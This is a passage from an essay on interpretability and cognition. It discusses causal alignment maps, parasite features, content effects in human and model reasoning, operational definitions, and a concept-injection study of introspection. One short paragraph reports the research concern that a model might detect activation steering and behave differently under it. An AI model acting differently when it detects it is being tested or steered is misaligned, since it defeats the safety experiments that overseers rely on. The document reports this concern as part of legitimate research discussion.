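Sutter and colleagues first used the task with two pairs of objects. With linear maps, which here were rotations or reflections, accuracy for the expected algorithm fell substantially in the network's third layer. This suggested that the algorithm's variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights. Accuracy for another algorithm, which copies the first object and then works out the answer, stayed at about 50% with every kind of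 map. The researchers attributed this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained, which in practice could not fit every algorithm.

They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. A model with 410 million parameters began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps. With a complex non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect before, during and after training. With a linear map, accuracy rose roughly along with the model's performance on the task and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

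A model with random weights doesn't compute who gets the mango, so the map must have supplied that computation. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The formal definition also requires a network's ordinary answers to agree with the algorithm's, so we could rule out untrained models by checking their answers before swapping anything. This check wouldn't rule out a trained model that gets the right answers by some other method, which is the case people usually disagree about.

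### Several algorithms in one network

More than one explanation can fit a network, even without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

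The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so the researchers could search it thoroughly. They tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' variables to groups of units that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the other direction, first finding 85 parts of the network that could do the task by themselves and then interpreting the units as logic gates. Each part had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations. The success of two different algorithms is harder to dismiss than the existence of explanations that differ only in which units they include, since those may not seem very different.

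Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of successful matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. But networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, at least up to four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks but also uses the same units for far more tasks, so it isn't clear whether it would have more or fewer explanations per task. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why.

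Some of this variety is harmless. We can describe the tally device as tracking a token on the ring, a token on an endless line or a pair of counts. All three descriptions are true, because the counts determine the position on the line, which determines the position on the ring. Méloux and colleagues study explanations at the same level of detail that propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

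*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that there can be several alignment maps between the same two causal models, and treats this as a general feature of the framework, not something specific to exclusive or. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is.

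One response is to stop expecting a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An engineer who can use one explanation to predict and control a network may not mind that another would work as well. This response is less satisfying for someone who wants to know which of two algorithms the network is running, because it leaves that question unanswered.

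### Are linear maps safe?

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can stretch, rotate and add activations but can't do much computing. This restriction makes technical sense because each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use a quantity that is encoded linearly.

On the ring, this would rule out the storage device. Suppose it stores R as 1 and L as −1, so that RRRL is (1, 1, 1, −1), with a sum of 2. To move the token to square 3, we could change the sum to −2, as in LLRL, and leave everything else about the stored numbers the same. That means subtracting 1 from each number, which gives (0, 0, 0, −2). The table has no entry for this, so the device fails. The same kind of change turns the tally device's r = 3, l = 1 into r = 1, l = 3, which it can handle. We must change only the sum, because the storage device still passes if we may replace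 its entire memory.

But suppose a third device stores the same numbers and adds them up only after the last instruction. It passes the linear test, because (0, 0, 0, −2) has the right sum. But passing the test gives us little reason to say that the device was following the token all along, rather than just storing numbers and doing the work at the end.

Linear maps also miss some real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that repeat sequences of symbols using a plainly non-linear code. The dilemma in Sutter and colleagues' title is that we may overlook a process the network does carry out if we insist on linear maps, but can find processes it doesn't carry out if we allow all maps.

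More seriously, linear maps can find processes that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imaginary rule that "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" a plural one, which a good language model doesn't follow. Suppose the model's activations include two numbers, one for the subject's gender and one that makes the verb plural when it is above zero. For "man" they are (−1, −0.5) and for "woman" (1, −0.5), so both get singular verbs.

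A linear map can treat the sum of the two numbers as a single variable. The sum is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". If we give the "man" sentence the sum from the "woman" sentence and keep the difference between the numbers the same, both numbers go up by 1, to (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural. It looks as if gender controlled the verb, although the model never used the first number to choose the second.

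Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They proved that linear maps can create parasite features whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output, and they proved a similar result for rotations under stricter assumptions. In experiments, they found a map for the gender rule in Pythia-1b, a language model that handles English agreement well.

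Their more worrying example could easily have convinced researchers. Adding 27 and 64 on paper involves carrying a 1. If Llama 3.1 8B also has a variable for the carry, then swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map produced the predicted changes. When the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map used, Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it seemed hardly to depend on them. The researchers could also make the same information about carrying change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no sensible account of carrying predicts.

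Networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small drop doesn't prove that Llama didn't use those dimensions. Removing them is still a useful check that interchange interventions alone wouldn't have provided. The storage device would pass this check, though, because it does need its memory.

The choice of linear maps is therefore mainly technical. It rests on a guess about how networks encode quantities, and experiments can show where that guess is wrong. The philosophical question is why a process should have to be easy to read in order to be running at all. We must ask this about the device that adds up its notes at the end.

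### How much work may the map do?

We could penalise complicated maps instead of banning them. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn to compute a quantity itself instead of reading it from the activations. They tried controlling for how much a probe could memorise, measuring the trade-off between complexity and accuracy, and preferring probes with short descriptions. According to Sutter and colleagues' 2025 paper, none of this settled the matter. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation either, and they ask why we should reject a completely different explanation just because it involves one more unit.

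On the ring, a penalty of this kind gives sensible results in the clear cases. The map for the tally device needs the same small calculation for a string of any length, whereas the map for the storage device has to account for another instruction each time the string grows. The block adder, which merges neighbouring instructions, is in between. To find the token's position after three instructions, a map could add the third to the net shift of the first two, but it would then be doing one step of the walk for the device. It is unclear how many such steps a map should be allowed to do.

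We have several ways to measure how much computation a mapping does, and choosing among them is largely a technical matter. But to set a limit on that computation, we have to decide how much of a process must happen inside a system before we say that the system carries it out, and we can't decide that by measuring complexity.

### Success on new inputs

A map that has only memorised its training examples should fail on others. In one of Sutter and colleagues' 2025 experiments, maps for the sentences about giving did badly when tested on names that weren't in their training data. Testing on new examples is an easy and effective check, and it makes the near-perfect scores on untrained models look much less impressive.

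It excludes maps that memorise, but not maps that compute. Our map for the storage device follows the stored instructions, so it finds the right square for every new string. Only a string too long for the table would expose the device, and using one would test the device's behaviour rather than the map.

Geiger and colleagues make new inputs central to their reply to the triviality theorem. They accept that a network implements a process whenever some translation makes the process an abstraction of the network. They allow strange translations, because even with those we can work out exactly how to intervene on the network to get the effects we want. But they hold that some true claims of implementation explain little.

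They illustrate this with another system that compares two pairs of objects. It computes whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but we can recover that from the other two variables, because the second pair matches exactly when they agree. Under this translation, the system implements the ordinary method of judging each pair and comparing the results. But to change its judgement of the first pair alone, we would have to rewire the part that computes the final answer, not just overwrite a value.

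If a child solved the task with shapes and faces by the ordinary method, we would expect them to solve it with arrows too, once they could tell up from down. We would have much less reason to expect this of a system that used the other method. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an explanation should describe the system in terms native to how it works, so that we can predict what it will do with new inputs or after more training. They cite a 2025 study by Huang and others in which causally relevant variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task.

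This reply separates two easily confused questions. People who ask whether a model is "really" adding usually mean the one about explanation. Geiger and colleagues say its answer depends partly on what we want to explain, and that the right restrictions on maps may differ between brains and networks, and from task to task. Whether a particular description predicts well is a technical question, but whether good prediction is what makes it true that one process is running rather than another is a philosophical one.

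### What training selected

Judging a mapping by its predictions also makes it hard to say that a network has made a mistake. Suppose a network gives the right square for every string except LLRLRRRR. The process "walk round the ring, but answer 0 for LLRLRRRR" then fits the network better than the ordinary walk. To say that the network follows the token but gets one string wrong, we need a reason to prefer the description that fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the ordinary walk might be simpler, or that a larger system might treat the odd answer as an error and correct it.

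Another possible reason is the network's history. If selection settles what a state represents, as many philosophers think, it might also settle which process a network is running. Training rewarded the network for naming the right square, so the odd answer would be a mistake rather than part of the process. An untrained network has no such history, so it would not be running any process of this kind, whatever mapping we applied to it. The rule linking gender to verbs would also be ruled out, because training on English text never rewarded it.

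If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the same weights as a trained network, the two networks would respond in the same way to every input and every intervention. Yet under this remedy, only the trained one would be following the token. That may be acceptable as a claim about what its states represent, but it is a strange claim about which computation is running.

A network's training history also narrows the options less than we might hope. Each of Méloux and colleagues' networks had a single training history, but almost all of those for which they found any explanation had several explanations. Training rewarded correct outputs, and both algorithms for exclusive or produce the same outputs. To say which algorithm training had selected, we would need to know which one the network was using, which is what the mapping was supposed to show.

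## Do people simulate, or do they match patterns too?

Critics who say that language models only match patterns usually assume that people do something better. On this view, someone who predicts that a glass will break on a tiled floor uses a causal model, an internal representation of things and how they affect each other, not just an association between "glass" and "break". A causal model should work the same way whatever things it represents. If someone knows that turning round doesn't change which way is north, it shouldn't matter whether the object to their north is a mountain or a painting.

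People often fail to apply a rule they can state. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas note that nearly all the adults they tested could define an even number, yet they often mistook numbers like 798 for odd. According to Studdiford and Lupyan, many people who get 798 right still say that it is "less even" than 400.

### Beliefs that get in the way of logic

Psychologists call it a content effect when the subject of a problem changes how well people reason about it, even though its logic stays the same. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. People who are told that all students read and that some readers write essays often accept the conclusion that some students write essays. If they are told instead that some readers are professors, they are much less likely to accept that some students are professors. Both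 arguments are invalid because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, may not include any students. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and others, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised another test in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, we must turn over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 can break it, but most people choose 3 and leave out 7. In one study, even academic mathematicians chose correctly less than half the time. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

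Lampinen and colleagues gave such problems to people and to language models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Both groups judged arguments more accurately when logic and belief agreed, and both tended to do better on card problems with realistic rules. But when they made mistakes on the card problems, people more often picked the two cards that the rule mentions, while the models more often picked a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply.

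Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the resemblance. The models may have copied people's mistakes from their training text, or people and models may both have learned to rely on belief because it is a useful guide when most of what they encounter is believable.

A more recent study, *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025), looked inside the models. It tested ten models on 1,280 arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and measured the content effect, which is how much plausibility influences a model's judgments of validity, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Qwen3-14B scored 0.213 when it answered immediately and 0.014 when it reasoned step by step first. Its accuracy on valid arguments with implausible conclusions rose from 61% to 93%.

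Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared the model's activations when it called an argument valid or invalid with its activations when it called a statement true or false. The two differences pointed in similar directions, so the model represented "valid" and "true" in partly the same way. Adding the "true" direction to the activations while the model judged an argument could reverse its judgment of validity. Across the ten models, this overlap was about as large with step-by-step reasoning as without it, although the reasoning removed most of the bias. They do not explain why. Perhaps the written steps had already determined the answer by the time the model stated it.

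### Soup, stoves and paintings

Logic puzzles are unusual problems, and people may reason better about everyday life. Studdiford and Lupyan therefore wrote 433 short problems about everyday causes and effects, in 11 categories. Each has a blank and two answers to choose from. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The blank is the outcome in some versions and the cause in others. In January 2025, the researchers collected answers online from 142 people, not counting 20 excluded for failing attention checks or answering too fast. Each person answered 55 problems. The researchers also tested 46 language models.

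People got 71% right. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and GPT-5.2 87%, while Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched people's, got 61%. Pure guessing would score 50%. People's accuracy varied a good deal between categories:

| What the problem is about | Example | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object changes state | Soup on the stove, stove on | 92% |
| An object doesn't change state as one might expect | Soup on the table, stove on | 79% |
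| An object moves | Ali pushes a wagon from behind | 88% |
| An object doesn't move as one might expect | Ali pushes a wagon from inside it | 70% |
| Left, right, front and behind, with distant places | A city is in front of Ali, who turns round | 75% |
| The same, with nearby objects | A painting is in front of Ali, who turns round | 67% |
| Compass directions, with distant places | A city is north of Ali, who turns round | 64% |
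| The same, with nearby objects | A painting is north of Ali, who turns round | 58% |

The remaining categories cover the relative positions of objects and directions that involve two people. Splitting each category by whether the problem was to find the outcome or the cause gave a correlation of 0.89 between people's accuracy and Gemma's preference for the right answer. People and Gemma were both good at predicting changes, but often predicted a change where there should be none.

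People could also get a problem right in one form and wrong in another. When told that the soup got colder although Ali had turned on the stove, 95% correctly inferred that it had been on the table. But when told that the soup was on the table and asked what happened to it, only 31% said that it got colder.

To find out whether people were just careless, the researchers tested a second group of 70 people (the methods section gives 49) and later repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People who got a question wrong the first time had almost four times the odds of getting it wrong again, compared with people who first got it right. Some people also wrote justifications for their wrong answers. Together, these results are good evidence against pure guessing, but if only wrong answers led to a repeat, it isn't clear where the researchers got the correct first answers for the comparison.

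In another experiment, the researchers changed only the object in each problem. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

### How many of the errors are errors?

The striking difference between coffee and stew may come from how people use stoves rather than from a failure to understand them. People often heat stew on a stove but rarely heat coffee on one. Someone who reads that stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may reasonably guess that Ali is about to heat the stew, since there is little other reason to mention the stove. The near-unanimous agreement also suggests that people understood the story in the same way, not that they all made a mistake by chance. Their answers depended on the content, but a causal model that included Ali's intentions could produce the same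 answers.

Some items in the appendix have an answer key that looks wrong:

- A painting is to Ali's left, and someone moves it to the left. The key says that it is now to Ali's right, and 30% of people agreed.
- Ali is holding a tennis ball, and a ping-pong ball is on the floor. The key says that Ali brings the balls closer together by dropping the ping-pong ball. Only 20% chose this over picking it up.
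- Milwaukee is south of Mark, who then walks somewhere and ends up northeast of Milwaukee. The key says that he walked west, and 27% agreed.

In another item, the answer marked correct is that a bowling ball stays close to Ali after Ali throws it. Only about 10% of people chose it, and the answer depends on how far we think Ali can throw.

Such items make people look worse at reasoning than they are. They can also inflate the number of shared errors, since Gemma 3 27B also preferred "picks up" and leaned towards "east" in the last two examples on the list. We can't estimate how many of the 433 items are faulty, because the appendix concentrates on those with the highest and lowest scores, where faulty items are most likely to appear.

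Many of the errors are genuine, though. If a box is east of Ali and Ali turns round, the box is still east of Ali, but only 36% of people said so. Swapping a distant city for a nearby object changed average accuracy on compass problems only from 64% to 58%, and the margins of error overlap.

### Which parts of a model produce human-like answers?

Shared errors don't show that people and models share a method, so Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads to find out which respond to a problem's structure and which to its content.

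Each problem had three versions that changed the structure and the right answer, and three that changed only the content. For "The painting is North of Ali", the structural versions replaced "North" with "South", "East" or "West", and the content versions replaced the painting with a vase, a plant or a statue.

They then estimated the effect of replacing one head's activations on the original problem with its activations on an altered version. They measured this effect as the change in the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. A head is abstraction-sensitive if changing the problem's structure has more effect than changing its content, and content-sensitive if the opposite is true. This distinction resembles Shea's between general and content-specific steps, but it is a matter of degree, and a head can respond to both structure and content.

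Gemma 4 12B had heads of both kinds, and the activations of both helped predict which problems people would find hard. The content-sensitive heads predicted this better, even after the researchers controlled for each problem's category, how common its word sequences were, and the model's own answers.

The researchers then removed heads by setting their output to zero. Removing even a few content-sensitive heads quickly weakened the correlation between the model's answers and people's accuracy. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than removing random ones. The correlation was about 0.2 lower with content-sensitive heads removed than with abstraction-sensitive or random heads removed. Across 15 models, the gap was a little over 0.1. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models answer as people do because they match patterns, and that people probably rely heavily on pattern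 matching too.

### From the model to the person

The experiment shows that content-sensitive heads contribute to the match with people, but they could do so for several reasons. Removing them also reduced the models' accuracy more than removing other kinds of heads did. They tend to be in earlier layers, where they may help to establish what a sentence is about, and a system with a perfect causal model would need that information too. If we broke the part of the step tracker that reads L and R, its answers would no longer match those of a person who follows the token correctly, but we couldn't conclude from this that either the tracker or the person works by pattern matching.

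The design also favours the content-sensitive heads. The researchers were trying to explain why people find some problems harder than others. In the experiment with coffee and stew, the problems within each set differ only in content. A head that ignored content would respond to all of them in the same way, so it couldn't explain why people do better on one than on another, even if the model needed it to solve every problem.

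Another difficulty is that the most accurate language models resemble people less, since they avoid many of the mistakes people make. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that these models have learned to form abstractions better suited to the task, not more abstract representations. They may be right, but they didn't examine the models' internals, and the best language models might also use causal models more often. The evidence about attention heads comes from smaller models that answered immediately, whereas DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning first. It wrote more on the problems that people found hard, which suggests that whatever makes these problems hard for people also makes them harder for the model, even though it usually solves them.

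Above all, nobody observed the mechanisms in people, as Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge. The inference from language models to people therefore relies on similar answers, which different methods can produce. Studdiford and Lupyan also don't deny that people can form abstract causal models. They note that a person who says the painting has moved south can step back and see the mistake.

A narrower conclusion needs no assumption about how people's minds work. Critics often argue that a system doesn't reason if irrelevant changes to a problem change its answers. Such changes affect people's answers too, so by that standard people don't reason either. Anyone who thinks that people do reason must give up the argument or explain why the same kind of mistake counts only against machines.

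### Meaning from nonsense words

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas try to show that pattern matching can achieve much more than the phrase "mere pattern matching" suggests. In some experiments, they replaced most of the content words in a passage with nonsense, so that one sentence became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". By itself, this sentence could mean almost anything. Given the rest of the passage, also full of nonsense words, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

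Another passage asked whether *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch breakfast bacon, is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned it into a question about the flavour enhancer MSG. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", the model produced a question about *rookvlees*, Dutch smoked beef. The meat was still wrong, but the rest was very close to the original, including the detail that a couple had each eaten some before they read the label.

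Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, had GPT-5.1 translate 150 passages containing nonsense words. They used another model to score how similar each translation was to the original, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.59, versus 0.43 when they compared translations with random passages of the same genre. It stayed at 0.59 when they replaced every content word with "BLANK", which removed any clue from repeated nonsense words. It fell to 0.48 when they removed capital letters and numerals.

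The model didn't need to have seen the original text. In nine pairs of passages on matching topics, unpublished student essays scored 0.61 and texts from its training data scored 0.69, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model translated one of the student essays almost perfectly, with a score of 0.92. But the only text it recovered completely was an extract from *Great Expectations*, which was in its training data and scored 0.99. The scores are also rough, because a translation with the right gist and many wrong details could score about the same as one with the wrong gist and some correct details.

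Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas compare this ability to reading a blurred word with the help of the words around it, and call it a very human way of processing information. People can do some of the task, but they are much worse at it than models. In an earlier experiment that Lupyan and Yang describe, people read a 600-word children's story full of nonsense words. Of those readers, 38% correctly chose "an insect" as the meaning of "stronk", which stood for "cricket", compared with none of the people who hadn't read the story. This shows that people can also use the structure of a text to work out meanings, but not that they do it the same way a model does.

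The experiments also don't separate pattern matching from reasoning. Lupyan and Yang found that models with only basic pretraining couldn't do the task, and that only reasoning models did it well. Those models may have proposed translations, checked them against the rest of the passage and revised them. This fits the claim that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence, but suggests other ingredients matter too.

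Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think people manage mathematics and science because tools such as numerals, diagrams and written notation extend a mind that works by matching patterns. Someone who struggles to follow RRRLRRRR round the ring in their head can write down the square after each instruction. They then take one easy, familiar step at a time and don't have to remember their position. Together, the person and the paper work like the step tracker, however the person would solve the problem alone.

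Engineers can give a language model similar help. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that translates arguments into logical formulas and passes them to a theorem prover, which checks whether the arguments are valid. The prover receives only symbols, so a conclusion's believability can't affect its result. The system was an entry in a competition that penalised content effects. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes another entry, the organisers divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE measures how much a conclusion's believability affected the answers.

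### Too little time, or no causal model?

Other researchers hold that people do have abstract causal models but lack the time, memory or mental effort to use them fully. Studdiford and Lupyan cite Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths, Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, among others, for this view. To work out where a painting is after Ali turns round, a person might have to imagine Ali turning in the room while the compass directions stay fixed. It is easier to use the rule that things in front of us end up behind us when we turn. This shortcut usually works, so a sensible person with limited time might use it and sometimes be wrong.

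These errors would be systematic, because the same shortcut fails on the same problems each time. The retest is therefore evidence against guessing and lapses of attention, but not against this view. Content effects don't refute it either, since people would take more shortcuts with familiar subjects.

Extra time and effort should reduce the errors if people have a causal model that they aren't using. The evidence is mixed. In Lampinen and colleagues' card test, people who took longer were more accurate. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, did better than chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. Slower people may have been more careful or better at logic, so randomly assigning people different amounts of time would be a better test. A bonus for good performance made no significant difference.

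Even a clear benefit from extra time wouldn't show whether people simulate or match patterns. Step-by-step reasoning nearly removed the content effect in Qwen3-14B, but we can't infer that it already had an abstract model of logic and needed the steps to use it. Writing out the steps might have helped by dividing a hard problem into smaller ones with familiar patterns, and extra time might help people in the same way.

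A better experiment would test how far a correction generalizes. Suppose we explain to people that a stove heats only what is on it, so the stew on the table gets colder. Those who already had the right causal model should then answer correctly about a kettle beside a campfire, where the objects are different but the causes are the same, and still say that stew on the stove gets warmer. People who rely on patterns tied to content should improve more on questions about curry than on ones about the kettle, and some might start to say that stew gets colder wherever it is. The retest can't show which of these happens, because it repeated the same questions.

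A person may simulate in some domains and match patterns in others. An experienced cook might have a causal model of heat but only habits for compass directions, and the reverse might be true of a sailor.

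## Can an operational definition replace the philosophical question?

We could define simulation by a test instead of asking what it is. For example, a device could count as simulating the token's walk round the ring if it names the right square for strings of a hundred instructions. Such definitions became popular in physics in the 1920s and in psychology soon afterwards, and philosophers have argued about them ever since.

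### Length as a procedure

The physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. All the existing gauges broke down, so he had to invent new ways of measuring pressure. He also thought that Einstein's theory of relativity had exposed physicists' bad habit of assuming that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, without specifying how anyone would find out. Bridgman (1927) concluded in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

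Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house, we lay a rod against it, mark where the rod ends, move the rod along to the mark and count how often we repeat this. In his view, that procedure is what the length of a house means. We can measure a slow streetcar the same way by boarding it, but we can't do this with a star or a fast-moving particle. To measure the distance to the moon, we have to time a flash of light there and back. Bridgman held that different procedures strictly define different concepts, which should have different names. He allowed scientists to keep a single name for convenience if the procedures gave the same results wherever both could be used.

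Tests for simulating the walk raise the same problem. The block adder passes the test with a hundred instructions but fails one that requires a simple probe to read the token's position after every instruction. Because the two tests give different results for the same device, even Bridgman's allowance for convenience doesn't justify using one name for what they measure. A strict operationalist would treat "Does the block adder simulate the walk?" as two questions, one answered yes and the other no, and would see nothing left to dispute.

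### Why philosophers gave it up

Psychologists liked operational definitions because they replaced private experience with things anyone could check. Edward Tolman, who studied rats, measured hunger as the time since an animal's last meal, though he didn't deny that hunger is a feeling. This procedure is useful, but a sick rat may have no appetite after a day without food. If hunger just means the time since the last meal, we can't say that the procedure mismeasured this rat's hunger. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Hasok Chang credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with the general objection that if a procedure defines a concept, the procedure is automatically valid. It then makes no sense to ask whether the procedure measures what it should.

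The philosopher Carl Hempel added that science would break up into an endless number of concepts, one for each way of measuring length or temperature. Scientists want laws that connect many observations, and they often revise their procedures as they discover such laws.

To revise a procedure, however, they need some idea of what it should measure. Hasok Chang describes how the eighteenth-century potter Josiah Wedgwood tried to measure the heat of his kilns, which vaporised mercury and melted glass. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks at very high temperatures, so he used the amount of shrinkage as his scale. Strictly speaking, this defined a new quantity, and he couldn't have been wrong about it. But when he converted the scale to Fahrenheit, one of his furnaces came out at 21,877 degrees. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that silver melts very soon after it becomes bright red,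 so its melting point couldn't be four and a half times as high as red heat, as Wedgwood's figures implied. Daniell could show that something was wrong with the scale without a better thermometer, because chemists who used silver crucibles had seen how soon they melted, and it was common knowledge that a steady fire heats things steadily.

Bridgman later admitted that he had gone too far in equating meanings with operations. In 1953 he told a symposium on the subject that he had "created a Frankenstein".

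### Tests that can be wrong

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed an alternative in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955). They treated an attribute such as anxiety as a construct, something that a theory connects to many observations and that no single test defines. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, people should score higher before an exam than after it, and their scores should correlate more strongly with other signs of anxiety than with vocabulary size. When such a prediction fails, the questionnaire may be bad, the theory of anxiety may be wrong, or the experiment may be flawed. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the construct, and researchers establish this gradually by checking many predictions.

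We can treat simulation the same way. If it is a single property, then devices that succeed on long strings should usually have readable positions and give the predicted answers when we swap their internal states. The block adder does not fit this pattern. Either the probe test is too strict, or we have been using "simulation" for two different properties.

Hasok Chang agrees that operationalism fails as a theory of meaning but thinks Bridgman's advice is still good, both as a caution against extending a concept to unfamiliar cases without working out how to apply it there and as a way to make theories easier to test. People's confidence that kilns had temperatures rested on ordinary operations, such as heating things for longer and letting them cool. People have extended words like "reasoning" and "belief" from humans to language models much faster, with fewer such operations to connect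 the old uses to the new. Chang also cites Uljana Feest, who argues that psychologists often used operational definitions provisionally, to specify what they would treat as a sign of something while they were still investigating it.

### Three jobs for a definition

An operational definition can do at least three jobs:

- *Replacing a question.* We stop asking whether a machine thinks and ask only whether it passes, as Turing proposed.
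- *Supplying evidence.* We keep the old question and treat a pass as one fallible reason for a particular answer.
- *Making one meaning precise.* We pick one of the things that people mean by a word and state it exactly, as the definition of pattern matching by coverage does.

The same test can serve any of these purposes. Suppose the block adder passes the test with a hundred instructions. If the test replaces the question, then the block adder simulates the walk, and there is nothing left to discuss. If the test supplies evidence, we can still decide that the block adder doesn't simulate the walk, because the missing positions outweigh the right answers. If the test makes one meaning of "simulate" precise, we have learned that the block adder is a reliable tracker for strings of that length, and people who meant something else by the word can still disagree.

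### When the result is all we need

Suppose a warehouse has a cart that moves between five stations in a ring, and the owner wants software to track it. The software is tested on 3,000 strings drawn at random from the cart's normal work and gets them all right. Software that failed on one string in a thousand would have only about a 5% chance of passing this test, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. So the owner can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, and doesn't need to know whether the software works like the step tracker or the block adder.

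The result gives no such assurance if the cart's routes become much longer, so the owner should then want to know how the software works. Someone who favours replacing the question can accept this. If an engineer finds that the software merges blocks of instructions and runs out of layers after 128, the owner can predict when it will fail. Deciding whether merging blocks is "really" simulation would not improve that prediction.

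Some safety decisions can also be made without a theory of self-awareness. Researchers can steer a model by adding a pattern to its activations, for example to see how it behaves when it is more inclined to be honest. The experiment may mislead them if the model detects the change and behaves differently because of it, a concern that Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) discuss in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. To plan such experiments, developers need to know how often models detect steering and how they behave when they do.

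### The choices behind a test

The main objection is that we can't choose a test without already taking a side. Three tests of whether a device simulates the walk give three different verdicts:

| Test | Lookup table | Block adder | Step tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on strings of ten instructions | passes | passes | passes |
| Right on strings of a hundred instructions | fails | passes | passes |
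| Position readable after every instruction | fails | fails | passes |

Anyone who picks the top row agrees that only the answers matter. Picking the bottom row means deciding that the process consists of individual moves, which was the point in dispute about the block adder. It also requires deciding what counts as "readable", because the positions can be recovered from a record of the instructions alone with an unrestricted alignment map.

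Millière and Buckner make the same point about language models in general. Researchers' assumptions about meaning, representation and belief, which often go unstated, determine which evidence they count as relevant. A biological naturalist like Searle would not accept any of the three tests as a test of understanding, so their results could not settle a disagreement with him.

The warehouse owner also chose a test, but had a reason for the choice because the strings came from the work the software would do. If we only want to know whether a device simulates, we have no such purpose to guide us and have to rely on some idea of what simulation is. An operational definition can therefore replace the question for someone who states a purpose and reports only how the device did on the test, but not for someone who presents the result as an answer to the original question.

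For some decisions, we need an answer to the philosophical question. If we want to know whether a system suffers so that we can decide how to treat it, a test that reliably detects something else won't help.

### Injecting a thought

One of the most careful operational definitions in recent research concerns introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from Anthropic that first appeared online in 2025, counts a model's description of its own internal state as introspective if it meets four criteria:

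- *Accuracy.* The description is correct.
- *Grounding.* The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that has merely learned to call itself a transformer is accurate but not grounded.
- *Internality.* The influence doesn't pass through the model's own output. A model that notices that it keeps mentioning the sea, and concludes that something is wrong with it, fails this criterion.
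- *Metacognitive representation.* The model registers the state as a state of its own, and doesn't just blurt it out. Suppose that researchers stimulate the concept of love and ask a model what it is thinking about. It might begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because that word had become more likely.

To know whether a description is accurate, we need to know what is in the activations, so Lindsey put a known pattern there. To get a pattern for "dust", for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it was about to respond to "Tell me about dust", and subtracted the average of its activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it noticed one and what the thought was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the activations of one layer. The question was the same with or without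 the injection, so the model couldn't get the answer from the question.

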